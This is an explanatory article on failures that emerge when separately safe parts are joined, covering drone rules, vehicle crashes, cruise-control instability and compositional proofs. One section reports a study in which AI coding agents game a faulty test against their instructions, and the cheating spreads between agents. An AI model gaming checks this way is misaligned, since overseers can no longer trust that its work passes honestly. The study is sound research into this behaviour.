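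Arnaboldi and Aspinall analyse a real case of antagonism, the Facebook outage of 4 October 2021. A faulty update to the company's routers got past an automatic check. A safety procedure then took the company's DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, off the public internet. According to Arnaboldi and Aspinall, a security response also prevented engineers from repairing the servers remotely, so they had to go to the machines in person. The outage lasted about six hours. Arnaboldi and Aspinall drew their combined diagram afterwards, when they already knew which measures had clashed, so it is evidence that engineers can represent such a conflict but not that they would have found it in advance.

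### A drone that obeys both rules

Rules can be dangerous in combination even if they do not contradict each other. Suppose an operator controls a drone by radio, and each message carries a signature and the time it was sent. The security team writes a rule that the drone must drop the link if a message fails authentication, the check that it is genuine, current and from the operator. The drone rejects messages that look too old because an attacker could record a real order and replay it later. The safety team writes a rule that the drone must land at once if it loses the link, because nobody can then warn or redirect it.

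One afternoon the drone's clock is ten seconds fast. This has no effect on how it flies, since the flight controls do not use the time of day. Then the following happens:

1. The operator sends a routine message, which looks ten seconds old to the drone.
2. The drone rejects the message as a possible replay and drops the link.
3. The flight software detects that the link is gone and starts to land.
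4. The drone is above a busy road and comes down in the traffic.

The whole chain is

$$\text{clock error} \Rightarrow \text{failed authentication} \Rightarrow \text{lost link} \Rightarrow \text{landing}.$$

The second arrow is the security rule and the third is the safety rule. In the safety team's fault tree, a lost link is a rare radio fault and landing is the protection against it. In the security team's attack tree, the top event is a stranger taking control, and dropping the link prevents it. A harmless clock error is not an attack, and it does not affect the flight controls, so neither team has a reason to follow it further. (Security can also suffer without any safety rule, because joining parts that each keep a secret can sometimes reveal it.)

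Unlike the door's requirements, which contradicted each other whenever there was a fire and a burglar at the same time, the drone's two rules are compatible, and the drone follows both when it lands on the road. A search for contradictory requirements would therefore find nothing wrong. The project lacks a requirement about where the drone may land after losing its link, and neither team had a reason in its own model to write one.

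An attacker could use the same chain. An attacker who cannot forge a valid message may still be able to send an invalid one, and the drone will then drop the link and land. The attack tree has no branch for this, because the attacker never takes control.

Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, found a similar problem in a simulated chemical plant. They asked whether an attacker with access to the plant's office network could cause the reactor to rupture. They found no way to do so in a model with only attack steps and faults. When they added the plant's planned responses to faults, a planning program found a route, because one response gave the attacker access they had previously lacked. Podder and colleagues then confirmed every step on a test bench. The study covers only one simulated plant, but they took the responses from safety manuals and did not have to invent a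 careless one to get the result.

Either team could fix its rule for the drone. The drone could ignore a bad message and keep the link open, or it could fly to a clear field before landing. However, an open link gives an attacker more attempts, and flying to a field keeps the drone in the air longer with nobody in contact. Each fix changes something that the other team may have relied on, so both teams would need to check it.

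### When two barriers fail together

Engineers often protect against an accident with two barriers, either of which can prevent it alone. Suppose each barrier fails on one occasion in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together with probability

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. Now suppose that a single event, with a probability of 0.0001, disables both. It might be an error in a clock that both barriers use. The probability that both fail becomes

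$$0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.000101.$$

With the shared cause, the chance that both barriers fail together is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than without it. Yet tests of either barrier alone would barely show the change, because each one's failure rate rises only from 0.001 to 0.0011. To discover the shared cause, engineers would have to examine what the barriers have in common or record how often they fail on the same occasion.

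A fault tree can include a shared cause, such as a clock that two barriers depend on, if the engineers know about it. They draw it as one basic event that feeds both branches, and it then forms a minimal cut set by itself. This is harder if one barrier is in the safety team's tree and the other is in the security team's. Whether or not the teams include the clock, no calculation on either tree covers both barriers.

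Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also treats faults as independent and calls this standard in fault tree analysis. This assumption is often reasonable for parts that wear out separately, but it is harder to defend for attacks, because an attacker will look for one weakness that defeats both barriers, or wait until one is out of service.

### What the Twente survey found

A better notation might help engineers describe these interactions. Kolb and colleagues surveyed the formalisms (modelling languages with defined rules) proposed for analysing safety and security together. They searched three publication databases for work up to 2020 using the words "safety" and "security", which gave 4,997 results. They cut these to 2,714 by focusing on model-based work, then narrowed them further. Three reviewers independently assessed the remaining papers, and each paper needed approval from at least two. This left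 14 formalisms, which they tried to use to model the locked door.

Seven of the 14 combine fault trees with attack trees. All 14 merge existing notations without adding a construct specifically for interactions between safety and security, or a new way to measure them. Kolb and colleagues conclude that these interactions are still poorly understood. They propose stricter definitions and observe that reinforcement does not always work in both directions.

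Even so, five of the formalisms (attack-fault trees, Boolean-driven Markov processes, Bayesian networks, Event-B and Alloy) can express all four interactions with general-purpose tools. This can be awkward. In attack-fault trees, for example, engineers have to represent antagonism by adjusting the probabilities of two events so that one rules out the other. More importantly, engineers usually have to know about an interaction before they can model it, and nobody knew about the one in the drone case.

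Alloy, a language for describing structures and checking statements about them, partly solves this problem. Its software tries every configuration up to a chosen size and shows the user any that breaks a requirement. When Kolb and colleagues changed their Alloy model so that people could always escape a fire, the door no longer kept burglars out. An engineer could discover a conflict this way without having entered it, but would still have to put the door, the fire and the burglar into one model.

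The survey gives little evidence about how these methods would work on a whole aircraft. Most of the published examples were small, and the largest of the fault and attack trees had 24 gates. Kolb and colleagues also excluded methods based on text rather than models, so their findings do not apply to those methods.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. Kolb and colleagues had found no proper study of trade-offs between safety and security, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg has since provided a fast way to calculate how an attacker's chance of success rises with spending when faults also contribute. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) adds defences to the merged trees, and *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) develops ways to query them. Soltani and colleagues, three of whom work in the Twente group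 that produced the survey, still cite its conclusion that no model represents the interactions precisely.

### Putting a number on the connection

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, take a different approach for connected vehicles. They do not draw the interaction but represent its strength by a number. Let $F_s(t)$ be the probability that a hardware fault has disabled a car's driver-assistance system by time $t$, and let $F_c(t)$ be the probability that a cyberattack on it has succeeded by then. The probability that both have happened is

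$$P(t) = C\big(F_s(t),\, F_c(t)\big),$$

where $C$ is a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. If faults and attacks are independent, $C$ just multiplies the two probabilities. If they are as closely linked as possible, $C$ gives the smaller of the two. In one common version, a parameter $\rho$ between −1 and 1 sets the strength of the link, and $\rho = 0$ means independence.

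Li and colleagues model hardware faults with the Weibull distribution, a standard choice for parts whose failure rate changes with age. In their attack model, attempts become more frequent and more likely to succeed as attackers gain experience. Both rates fall once the defenders install a patch.

The attack data come from a hacking contest in which 48 teams attacked 16 driver-assistance systems over 72 hours. The teams made 161,559 attacks in the first 56 hours, and Li and colleagues used the contest's counts to estimate how the attack rate grows. No attack succeeded, so they assumed a success rate, starting at 3 in 100,000. They also had no data set of faults and attacks in the same component, so they chose the values of $\rho$ themselves.

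For new equipment, in the early period when hidden defects come to light, their model gives these results after 200 hours:

| Assumed link between faults and attacks | Probability of both | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Negative ($\rho = -0.65$) | 0.0020 | 0.4977 |
| None ($\rho = 0$) | 0.0259 | 0.4738 |
| Positive ($\rho = 0.65$) | 0.0543 | 0.4454 |

The probability of a fault is 0.0587 and that of a successful attack is 0.4410 in every row. The last column is their sum minus the probability of both. A positive link more than doubles the chance that both occur, compared with independence. But if either failure alone can cause harm, the same link slightly reduces the risk, because more of the failures occur in the same cars. Assuming independence can therefore make a system look safer or more dangerous than it is, depending on whether the top event sits above an AND gate or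 an OR gate.

Li and colleagues also find that patching after 48 hours instead of 24 roughly doubles the chance of a double failure in this version of the model. That result, like the table, depends on the values they assumed. The study is good evidence that the strength of the link can matter a great deal, but it does not measure that strength in real cars. They also report that a second model, which estimates how much attacks and faults each make the other more likely, can behave erratically when the patch comes late or the link is strong.

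A copula also does not describe a mechanism. For the drone, it could give the probability that a clock error and a lost link occur on the same flight, but it would not show that one causes the other or that there is a road below. Even to estimate $\rho$, an operator would need records of faults and attacks on the same aircraft, including the many that did no harm.

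## What do accidents and experiments show about missed interactions?

Investigators have reconstructed a few autonomous vehicle accidents almost second by second, in enough detail to show which parts interacted and what the engineers of each part had assumed. These cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because people rarely write reports on trips that go well. Road tests and software experiments help with this problem, because their designers choose what to test before they know the result.

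### Tempe: two braking systems, one switched off

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system. Both that system and Volvo's own emergency braking system, City Safety, could brake the car, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

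City Safety, Volvo's automatic braking system, was off when an Uber test car struck a pedestrian. According to the official US accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Volvo had let Uber design the car so that City Safety switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so either could misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands if both tried to brake. The engineers had noticed this interaction and removed it by disabling City Safety.

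Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
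| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It then treated the object as stationary or assigned it a typical goal, which for a bicycle in a traffic lane was to ride along that lane. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software, which was not designed to account for jaywalkers, kept treating her as a new object that was not crossing.

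The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when only braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared could have prevented the collision. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but the system did not alert her when it began, and she was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. After the pause, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard when doing so could only make a crash less severe.

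Uber's braking design therefore relied on an attentive operator, but people who supervise reliable automation tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with City Safety switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these are best-case figures, and Volvo was testing its own braking system.

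Little of this was emergent. The companies knew that the two braking systems interfered with each other, and the NTSB criticises Uber for switching one off without replacing everything it did. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's emergency braking available alongside its own system, so the conflict was solvable. The system made no provision for jaywalkers, which was a missing requirement. The combination of the pause and the operator's distraction comes closer to a missed interaction, because the pause was tolerable only if the operator was watching.

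Competing commands from a single supplier's features can also cause failures. In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures Using Many-Objective Search* (2018), Abdessalem and colleagues looked for such conflicts in simulations of two versions of an industrial self-driving system. Each version had four features (cruise control, emergency braking, pedestrian protection and traffic-sign recognition), and rules decided which feature's command reached the brakes and throttle. A search program generated traffic scenes and repeatedly modified those closest to exposing a conflict. It found more than twice as many failures as searches with either of two standard objectives. Engineers who knew the system confirmed that these were real faults they had missed when analysing the features and requirements. The comparison shows how well the search worked, but not how often such features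 conflict on the road.

### San Francisco, 2023: a pull-over with someone under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped on top of her. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise had designed this manoeuvre to reduce risk. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision the software either pulled the car over out of traffic or left it where it was, depending on who or what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why the software chose wrongly, and later filed Exponent's analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

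Exponent traced the movement to two wrong inputs. The software located an impact by checking where it had tracked objects just before. At that moment the lidar sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software registered a side impact. This triggered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane and could have stayed there, but the edge of the lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the car's position as a stopping place and the car moved on.

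Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, treats the case as one of functional insufficiency, which means that the system works as built but its design is not good enough for the situation. Koopman also criticises the industry term "minimal risk condition" for the state that such a manoeuvre is meant to reach, because it only means a stable stop and the risk need not be minimal. A pull-over reduces risk if the main danger is other traffic and nobody is under the car. Cruise's software did not check for a person under the car before moving it, although a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout.

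The car stopped because the woman's body resisted its motion and made one rear wheel turn out of step with the others, which triggered a protection meant for malfunctions. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The separate models did not describe this interaction either, but it happened to help.

The software had also missed an earlier connection. The car had tracked both the Nissan and the woman accurately, and almost five seconds before the car hit her, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the software did not account for two other road users colliding with each other. Exponent lists the failure to anticipate that she might end up in the car's lane as a contributing factor, though it concludes that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. Koopman disagrees, using Exponent's calculations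 to argue that immediate braking when she entered the lane would have avoided any contact. At that moment she was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead and the car was doing 18.4 mph. Assuming braking at 8 metres per second squared, it would have needed 4.2 metres to stop, leaving about 0.3 seconds to react.

The dragging was more plausibly emergent than anything in the Tempe crash, because it came from a combination of rules that the company had considered sensible. It was still predictable, since an engineer could have simulated what happens when the car pulls over after the software misjudges the point of impact. After the crash, Cruise ran extensive simulations, then recalled the software on 950 units and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary. The crash was the first in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian, but that figure does not measure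 how often the software had misjudged an impact without anyone being hurt.

### San Francisco, 2025: too many cars asking for help

Waymo's driverless cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before going. This is cautious for a single car at a dark junction, but on 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco.

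In a filing with the same regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Lights were failing by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

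The trouble began some time after the first lights went dark, as one would expect with a queue. In an invented example, ten assistants can each answer two requests a minute, or 20 in total. Hardly any car waits long if 15 requests arrive each minute, but if 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another five minutes for an answer. The growth eventually slows because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then the cars are blocking the street.

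Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. That number overstates the problem with dark signals, since it includes stops for congestion and other causes, and more than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Both counts come from Waymo, which has an interest in how the event looks.

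The surge also weakened another safeguard, a Waymo hotline that emergency services can call when a driverless car blocks a fire engine. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the city's dispatchers called it 31 times during the outage, and that emergency personnel were on hold for 53 minutes at least once. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests. The power cut was a shared cause, like the faulty clock that disabled two barriers at once, but it affected hundreds of cars and the people who were supposed to help them.

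According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Someone would have had to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the operator manages each car independently.

A backlog is a property of the fleet and its assistants together, so it meets the definition of emergence as something new at the level of the whole, but it also follows from simple arithmetic. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment, that the rule had worked in smaller outages, and that it is now adapting the rule to its current scale. The requirements lacked a limit on how long a car may wait when many others are also asking for help. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often.

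### Cruise control in a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. A car can do this safely and still brake slightly more than the car it follows. In a long line of such cars, the slowdown grows as it passes backwards, which makes the line string unstable. A line is string stable if the slowdown shrinks instead.

Suppose each car multiplies the drop in speed by a gain $g$. After $n$ cars, an initial drop $d_0$ has become

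$$d_n = d_0\, g^n.$$

If each car multiplies the speed drop of the car ahead by an assumed gain of 1.2, a drop of 2 km/h grows to $2 \times 1.2^{10} \approx 12$ km/h after ten cars. With a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to 0.7 km/h.

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of seven widely available 2018 car models from two makers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed a lead car through a series of speed changes, and the researchers fitted a mathematical model to the results. All seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distances.

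They then put seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car, which slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked more than the one in front. The last fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and returned control to the driver. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph over seven cars, an average gain of about 1.23 per car.

The fitted model shows how a car can pass a test on its own and still fail in a line. Leaving out the sensor delay, the following car's acceleration is

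$$\frac{dv}{dt} = k_1\,(s - \eta - h v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v).$$

Here $v$ is its speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, $\eta$ the gap at standstill, and $h$ the time gap it tries to keep. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly it corrects errors in distance and in speed. If both are positive, a single car always settles down behind a leader that drives steadily. For a line of cars, Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a stricter general condition, which for this model becomes

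$$k_1 h^2 + 2 k_2 h \ge 2.$$

For the car in the eight-vehicle test, at its shortest setting, Gunter and colleagues estimated $k_1 = 0.052$, $k_2 = 0.338$ and $h = 0.819$ seconds, which makes the left side only 0.59. With the same $k_1$ and $k_2$, the left side would reach 2 at a time gap of about 2.5 seconds. At the car's longest setting, the gap is 2.05 seconds, but the car also corrects errors more weakly, so the left side is only 0.74.

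Tests on pairs of cars were therefore enough to reveal the instability, if someone checked for it, but they predicted its size less accurately. When Gunter and colleagues simulated the eight-car line with the model from the paired tests, the last car slowed only to just under 34 mph, and its cruise control would have stayed on.

The growing slowdown is also a property of the whole line, and its cause is again largely a missing requirement. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude that commercial systems are still not string stable because makers prioritise comfort and smooth driving, which makes the cars slow to respond. In one Swedish test, response times ranged from 1.7 to 2.5 seconds. In another test, on public roads, lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to keep together safely.

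Human drivers also amplify slowdowns. Korbmacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. In a similar experiment with 21 vehicles, one car under automated control with a long time gap made the traffic noticeably smoother. Gunter and colleagues accept that even string-unstable cruise control might amplify slowdowns less than people do. Their seven car models are too few, and now too old, to represent the cars on today's roads, but the researchers did not choose them because of past failures.

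### AI agents that cheat in company

Software agents can also behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade cheating by writing code to pass the faulty test.

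Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33 percent) cheated. The file was still empty, so they could not have copied anyone.

A further experiment traced the difference to a sentence that appeared only in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave lone agents the same sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated. The jump from 7 to 33 percent came from the change in instructions, not from teamwork. If anything else differs when an engineer compares a part on its own with the same part in a system, the comparison may suggest an interaction that does not exist.

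The cheating spread between agents once they could see one another's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they went on to cheat on new tasks. Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The study covered 17 experiments, six models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid designed all the tasks to make cheating possible, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary work.

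This spread is a real interaction, and testing a lone agent with an empty file cannot reveal it. A better test, still using only one agent, could put an accepted cheat in the agent's file and measure how often the agent copies it, much as Gunter and colleagues measured how one car responds when the car ahead slows down.

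## Which guarantees survive when verified parts are joined?

A proof covers every run that its model allows, including runs that nobody has tested. When engineers join parts that were proved correct separately, some guarantees survive, but others fail even though every proof is right. Whether a guarantee survives depends on the assumptions in each proof about the other parts, and on whether the requirement concerns single runs or comparisons between runs.

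### Requirements on a single run

A trace is one run of a system written as a sequence of states, such as a drone's height, speed and battery charge at each moment of a flight. A trace property is a requirement that an engineer can judge on each trace by itself, for instance "the drone never flies above 120 metres". Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, treat a system as the set $T$ of traces it can produce, and a trace property as the set $P$ of traces that comply with it. The system has the property if all its traces comply:

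$$T \subseteq P.$$

Logicians distinguish two basic kinds of trace property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs by a definite moment, and nothing later can undo it. If the drone reaches 121 metres, the flight has broken the height limit. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the drone eventually obeys every order to land. No finite stretch of a flight can violate this, because the drone might still obey later. Every trace property is a safety property combined with a liveness property.

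A system can satisfy a safety property in this logical sense and still cause harm. Abadi and Lamport (1993) point out in *Composing Specifications* that a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property. A drone that cuts its motors at 50 metres also keeps to the height limit, but it may kill someone on the ground. A drone that never obeys an order to land violates only a liveness property, yet it can be just as dangerous. Adding a deadline turns the landing requirement into a logical safety property, because a drone that must obey within two seconds has either done so by then or failed.

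### What a proof assumes about the other parts

Suppose engineers prove that a flight controller never commands a tilt of more than 30 degrees, whatever inputs it receives. This guarantee survives when they connect the controller to other parts, because those parts only determine which inputs arrive, and the proof covers every possible input. Abadi and Lamport (1995) express this in *Conjoining Specifications* by writing each part's description as a logical formula. If the formulas are $S_1$ and $S_2$, the joined system is $S_1 \wedge S_2$, and anything that follows from $S_1$ alone still follows.

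Rushby's drone example is consistent with this. The controller and the sensor held the right height until a third program joined them and took away processor time that their proof had assumed they would get.

Few useful guarantees hold in every environment. A circuit designed to receive a 0 or a 1 on a wire may behave bizarrely if the voltage is halfway between them. Abadi and Lamport therefore specify a part by a guarantee $M$ and an assumption $E$ about its environment, which is everything outside the part, including the other parts. Contract-based design follows the same pattern. The assumption does not constrain the environment. A program's specification can assume that the user never presses two keys at once, but the program cannot stop the user from doing so. Whoever joins the parts has to show that each assumption is true.

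Abadi and Lamport illustrate this with a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. One process subtracts $b$ from $a$ whenever $a$ is larger, and the other subtracts $a$ from $b$ whenever $b$ is larger. Suppose a programmer changes the first process so that it copies $b$ and subtracts the copy a moment later. If $a = 12$ and $b = 8$ when it makes the copy, and something changes $b$ to 5 before the subtraction, the process still subtracts 8. The new version is correct only if $b$ stays the same while $a$ is larger. The second process meets this assumption because it changes $b$ only when $b$ is larger.

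### When two parts rely on each other

If the programmer changes both processes in this way, each relies on the other, and the argument for the whole program looks circular. Abadi and Lamport use an even smaller example to show when such an argument is sound. Two variables, $c$ and $d$, start at 0. One process keeps copying $d$ into $c$, and the other keeps copying $c$ into $d$. The following claims are all true:

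- $c$ is always 0 if $d$ is always 0, and $d$ is always 0 if $c$ is always 0.
- $c$ eventually becomes 1 if $d$ eventually does, and $d$ eventually becomes 1 if $c$ eventually does.

When the processes run together, both variables stay at 0 forever. Circular reasoning is therefore right to conclude that they are always 0, but wrong to conclude that they eventually become 1.

If either variable ever stopped being 0, there would be a first moment when it did. The process responsible would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which neither process does. This argument fails for "eventually 1", because a variable that never becomes 1 doesn't break the guarantee at any particular moment. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

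To make the argument exact, they require each guarantee to hold for one step longer than its assumption. If the environment has satisfied $E$ through step $n$, the part must satisfy $M$ through step $n+1$. The guarantees then support one another step by step from the start. Their Composition Theorem allows this circular reasoning when the assumptions are logical safety properties, but the guarantees may also include liveness properties.

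A drone could have the faulty kind of circular dependency. Suppose its flight computer starts the motors once the ground station gives clearance, and the station gives clearance once the motors are running. Both programs meet their specifications, but the drone never takes off. Adding deadlines would let an engineer find the fault by trying to verify either program. If each program must act within five seconds unless the other has already missed its deadline, both violate their specifications by waiting.

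By 1995 Abadi and Lamport had applied the theorem only to toy examples. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic case, a data store with two modules that call each other, one in C and the other in a small language modelled on Rust. One function in the Rust-like module picks a storage slot by dividing by the number of slots, so it relies on the C module never passing it a zero. The C module relies on the result being a valid slot number. Wu and colleagues verified the modules separately and then proved that the linked machine-level code is free of errors such as invalid memory access and division by zero. A proof assistant checked the argument.

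A system can be correct even if no such proof is found. Namjoshi and Trefler, in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, show that several circular rules cannot establish every true property of a joined system, and they provide one that can. Proving properties part by part is not necessarily easier than proving them for the whole system. Lamport warned colleagues that breaking a complete system into separate open parts "always means more work". He and Abadi expected the method to be most useful where the whole system is too large for automatic tools.

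### Two stable controllers that fail by taking turns

Control engineering has a well-known example of an assumption that is easy to overlook. Suppose a drone has two controllers, one for hovering and one for forward flight, and a supervisor program chooses between them at each step. Two numbers describe how far the drone is from its intended state, perhaps an error in height and an error in speed. At each step, the active controller multiplies this pair of errors by its matrix:

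$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it scales certain pairs without changing their proportions. If every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, repeated steps shrink all errors to zero. The only eigenvalue of either matrix is 0.5, so each controller is stable by itself. But if the supervisor alternates between them, two steps have the combined effect

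$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are about 4.49 and 0.014. Some errors therefore grow about 4.49 times every two steps.

Here are the errors when the drone starts at $(0, 1)$:

| Step | Controller A only | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| 2 | (2, 0.25) | (1, 4.25) |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.125) | (9, 2.125) |
| 4 | (1, 0.0625) | (4.5, 19.06) |

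Controller A turns an error in the second number into a larger one in the first, then shrinks both. Controller B does the same with the numbers reversed. If the supervisor switches controllers at every step, each controller enlarges the error the other has just produced, and neither runs long enough to remove it.

Both stability proofs are correct, but each assumes that its controller stays on. The supervisor can satisfy a weaker assumption. After $m$ steps of controller A, the combined matrix is

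$$A^m = 0.5^m \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4m \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For $m = 5$, this reduces the overall size of the error (the square root of the sum of the squares) to at most about 0.63 times its previous value, and longer periods reduce it further. The same holds for B. The errors therefore die away if the supervisor always keeps a controller on for at least five steps. Four steps are slightly too few, because alternating every four steps makes some errors grow by about 0.8% in each eight-step cycle.

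### Requirements that compare runs

Suppose a delivery company promises that nobody who listens to a drone's radio can tell which house it is flying to. Checking this promise requires comparing flights to different houses to see whether a listener could tell them apart, which a recording of one flight cannot show.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. Mathematically, it is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of the acceptable systems. A system $T$ satisfies the hyperproperty $H$ if it is on the list:

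$$T \in H.$$

Hyperproperties cover more than secrecy. The requirement that the average response time over all runs be below one second is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

Engineers can check some hyperproperties by treating two copies of a system as one larger system, a technique called self-composition. If two traces are enough to reveal any violation, the requirement becomes a trace property of the pair. For the drone, the engineers would give the copies different addresses but the same public inputs, then look for any difference in their radio traffic. According to Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, existing tools for TLA, the logic Abadi and Lamport used, can check many security requirements this way.

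### Two harmless outputs that reveal a secret

Secrecy can fail when engineers join two parts, even if neither part reveals anything about the secret alone. Let $s$ be a secret bit, such as 1 if the drone is carrying medicine and 0 if not. Let $k$ be a random key that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever $s$ is. An encryption unit broadcasts $s \oplus k$, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or, abbreviated XOR) gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. A diagnostic unit writes $k$ to a log.

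| Secret $s$ | Key $k$ | Broadcast $s \oplus k$ | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Whether $s$ is 0 or 1, the broadcast is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so someone who hears only the broadcast learns nothing about the cargo. The log is random too. But someone who has both can calculate

$$(s \oplus k) \oplus k = s$$

and knows the secret for certain.

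Both units work as designed. The diagnostic unit never receives $s$, so testing it for leaks of $s$ will find none. The trace properties also survive, since the encryption unit still broadcasts $s \oplus k$ in every run. If the log contained a separate random bit instead of the same key, the two outputs together would reveal nothing about $s$. The encryption unit's secrecy therefore depends on the assumption that no other part reveals its key, and the team building the diagnostic unit needs to know about that assumption.

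### Which secrecy guarantees survive

Abadi and Lamport's theorem does not cover most secrecy requirements, because they are not trace properties. This matters because some natural definitions of secrecy can fail when systems are joined. One requires that someone who sees only the public side of a system cannot deduce its confidential inputs. According to lecture slides from UC Davis (2026), joining systems that have this property does not always produce a system that has it.

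*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) proposes a requirement called restrictiveness, which limits what users can infer about sensitive information. Any system made by connecting restrictive parts is also restrictive.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, compared several definitions under different ways of joining systems. Two systems may run side by side without exchanging anything. In a cascade, the first sends its output to the second. With feedback, the second also sends output back to the first. The table shows what happens when both systems meet the same requirement:

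| Requirement | What it demands | Side by side or cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible confidential history can occur with any possible public history | Survives | Survives |
| Noninference | Deleting all confidential events from a possible run leaves a possible run | Survives | Survives |
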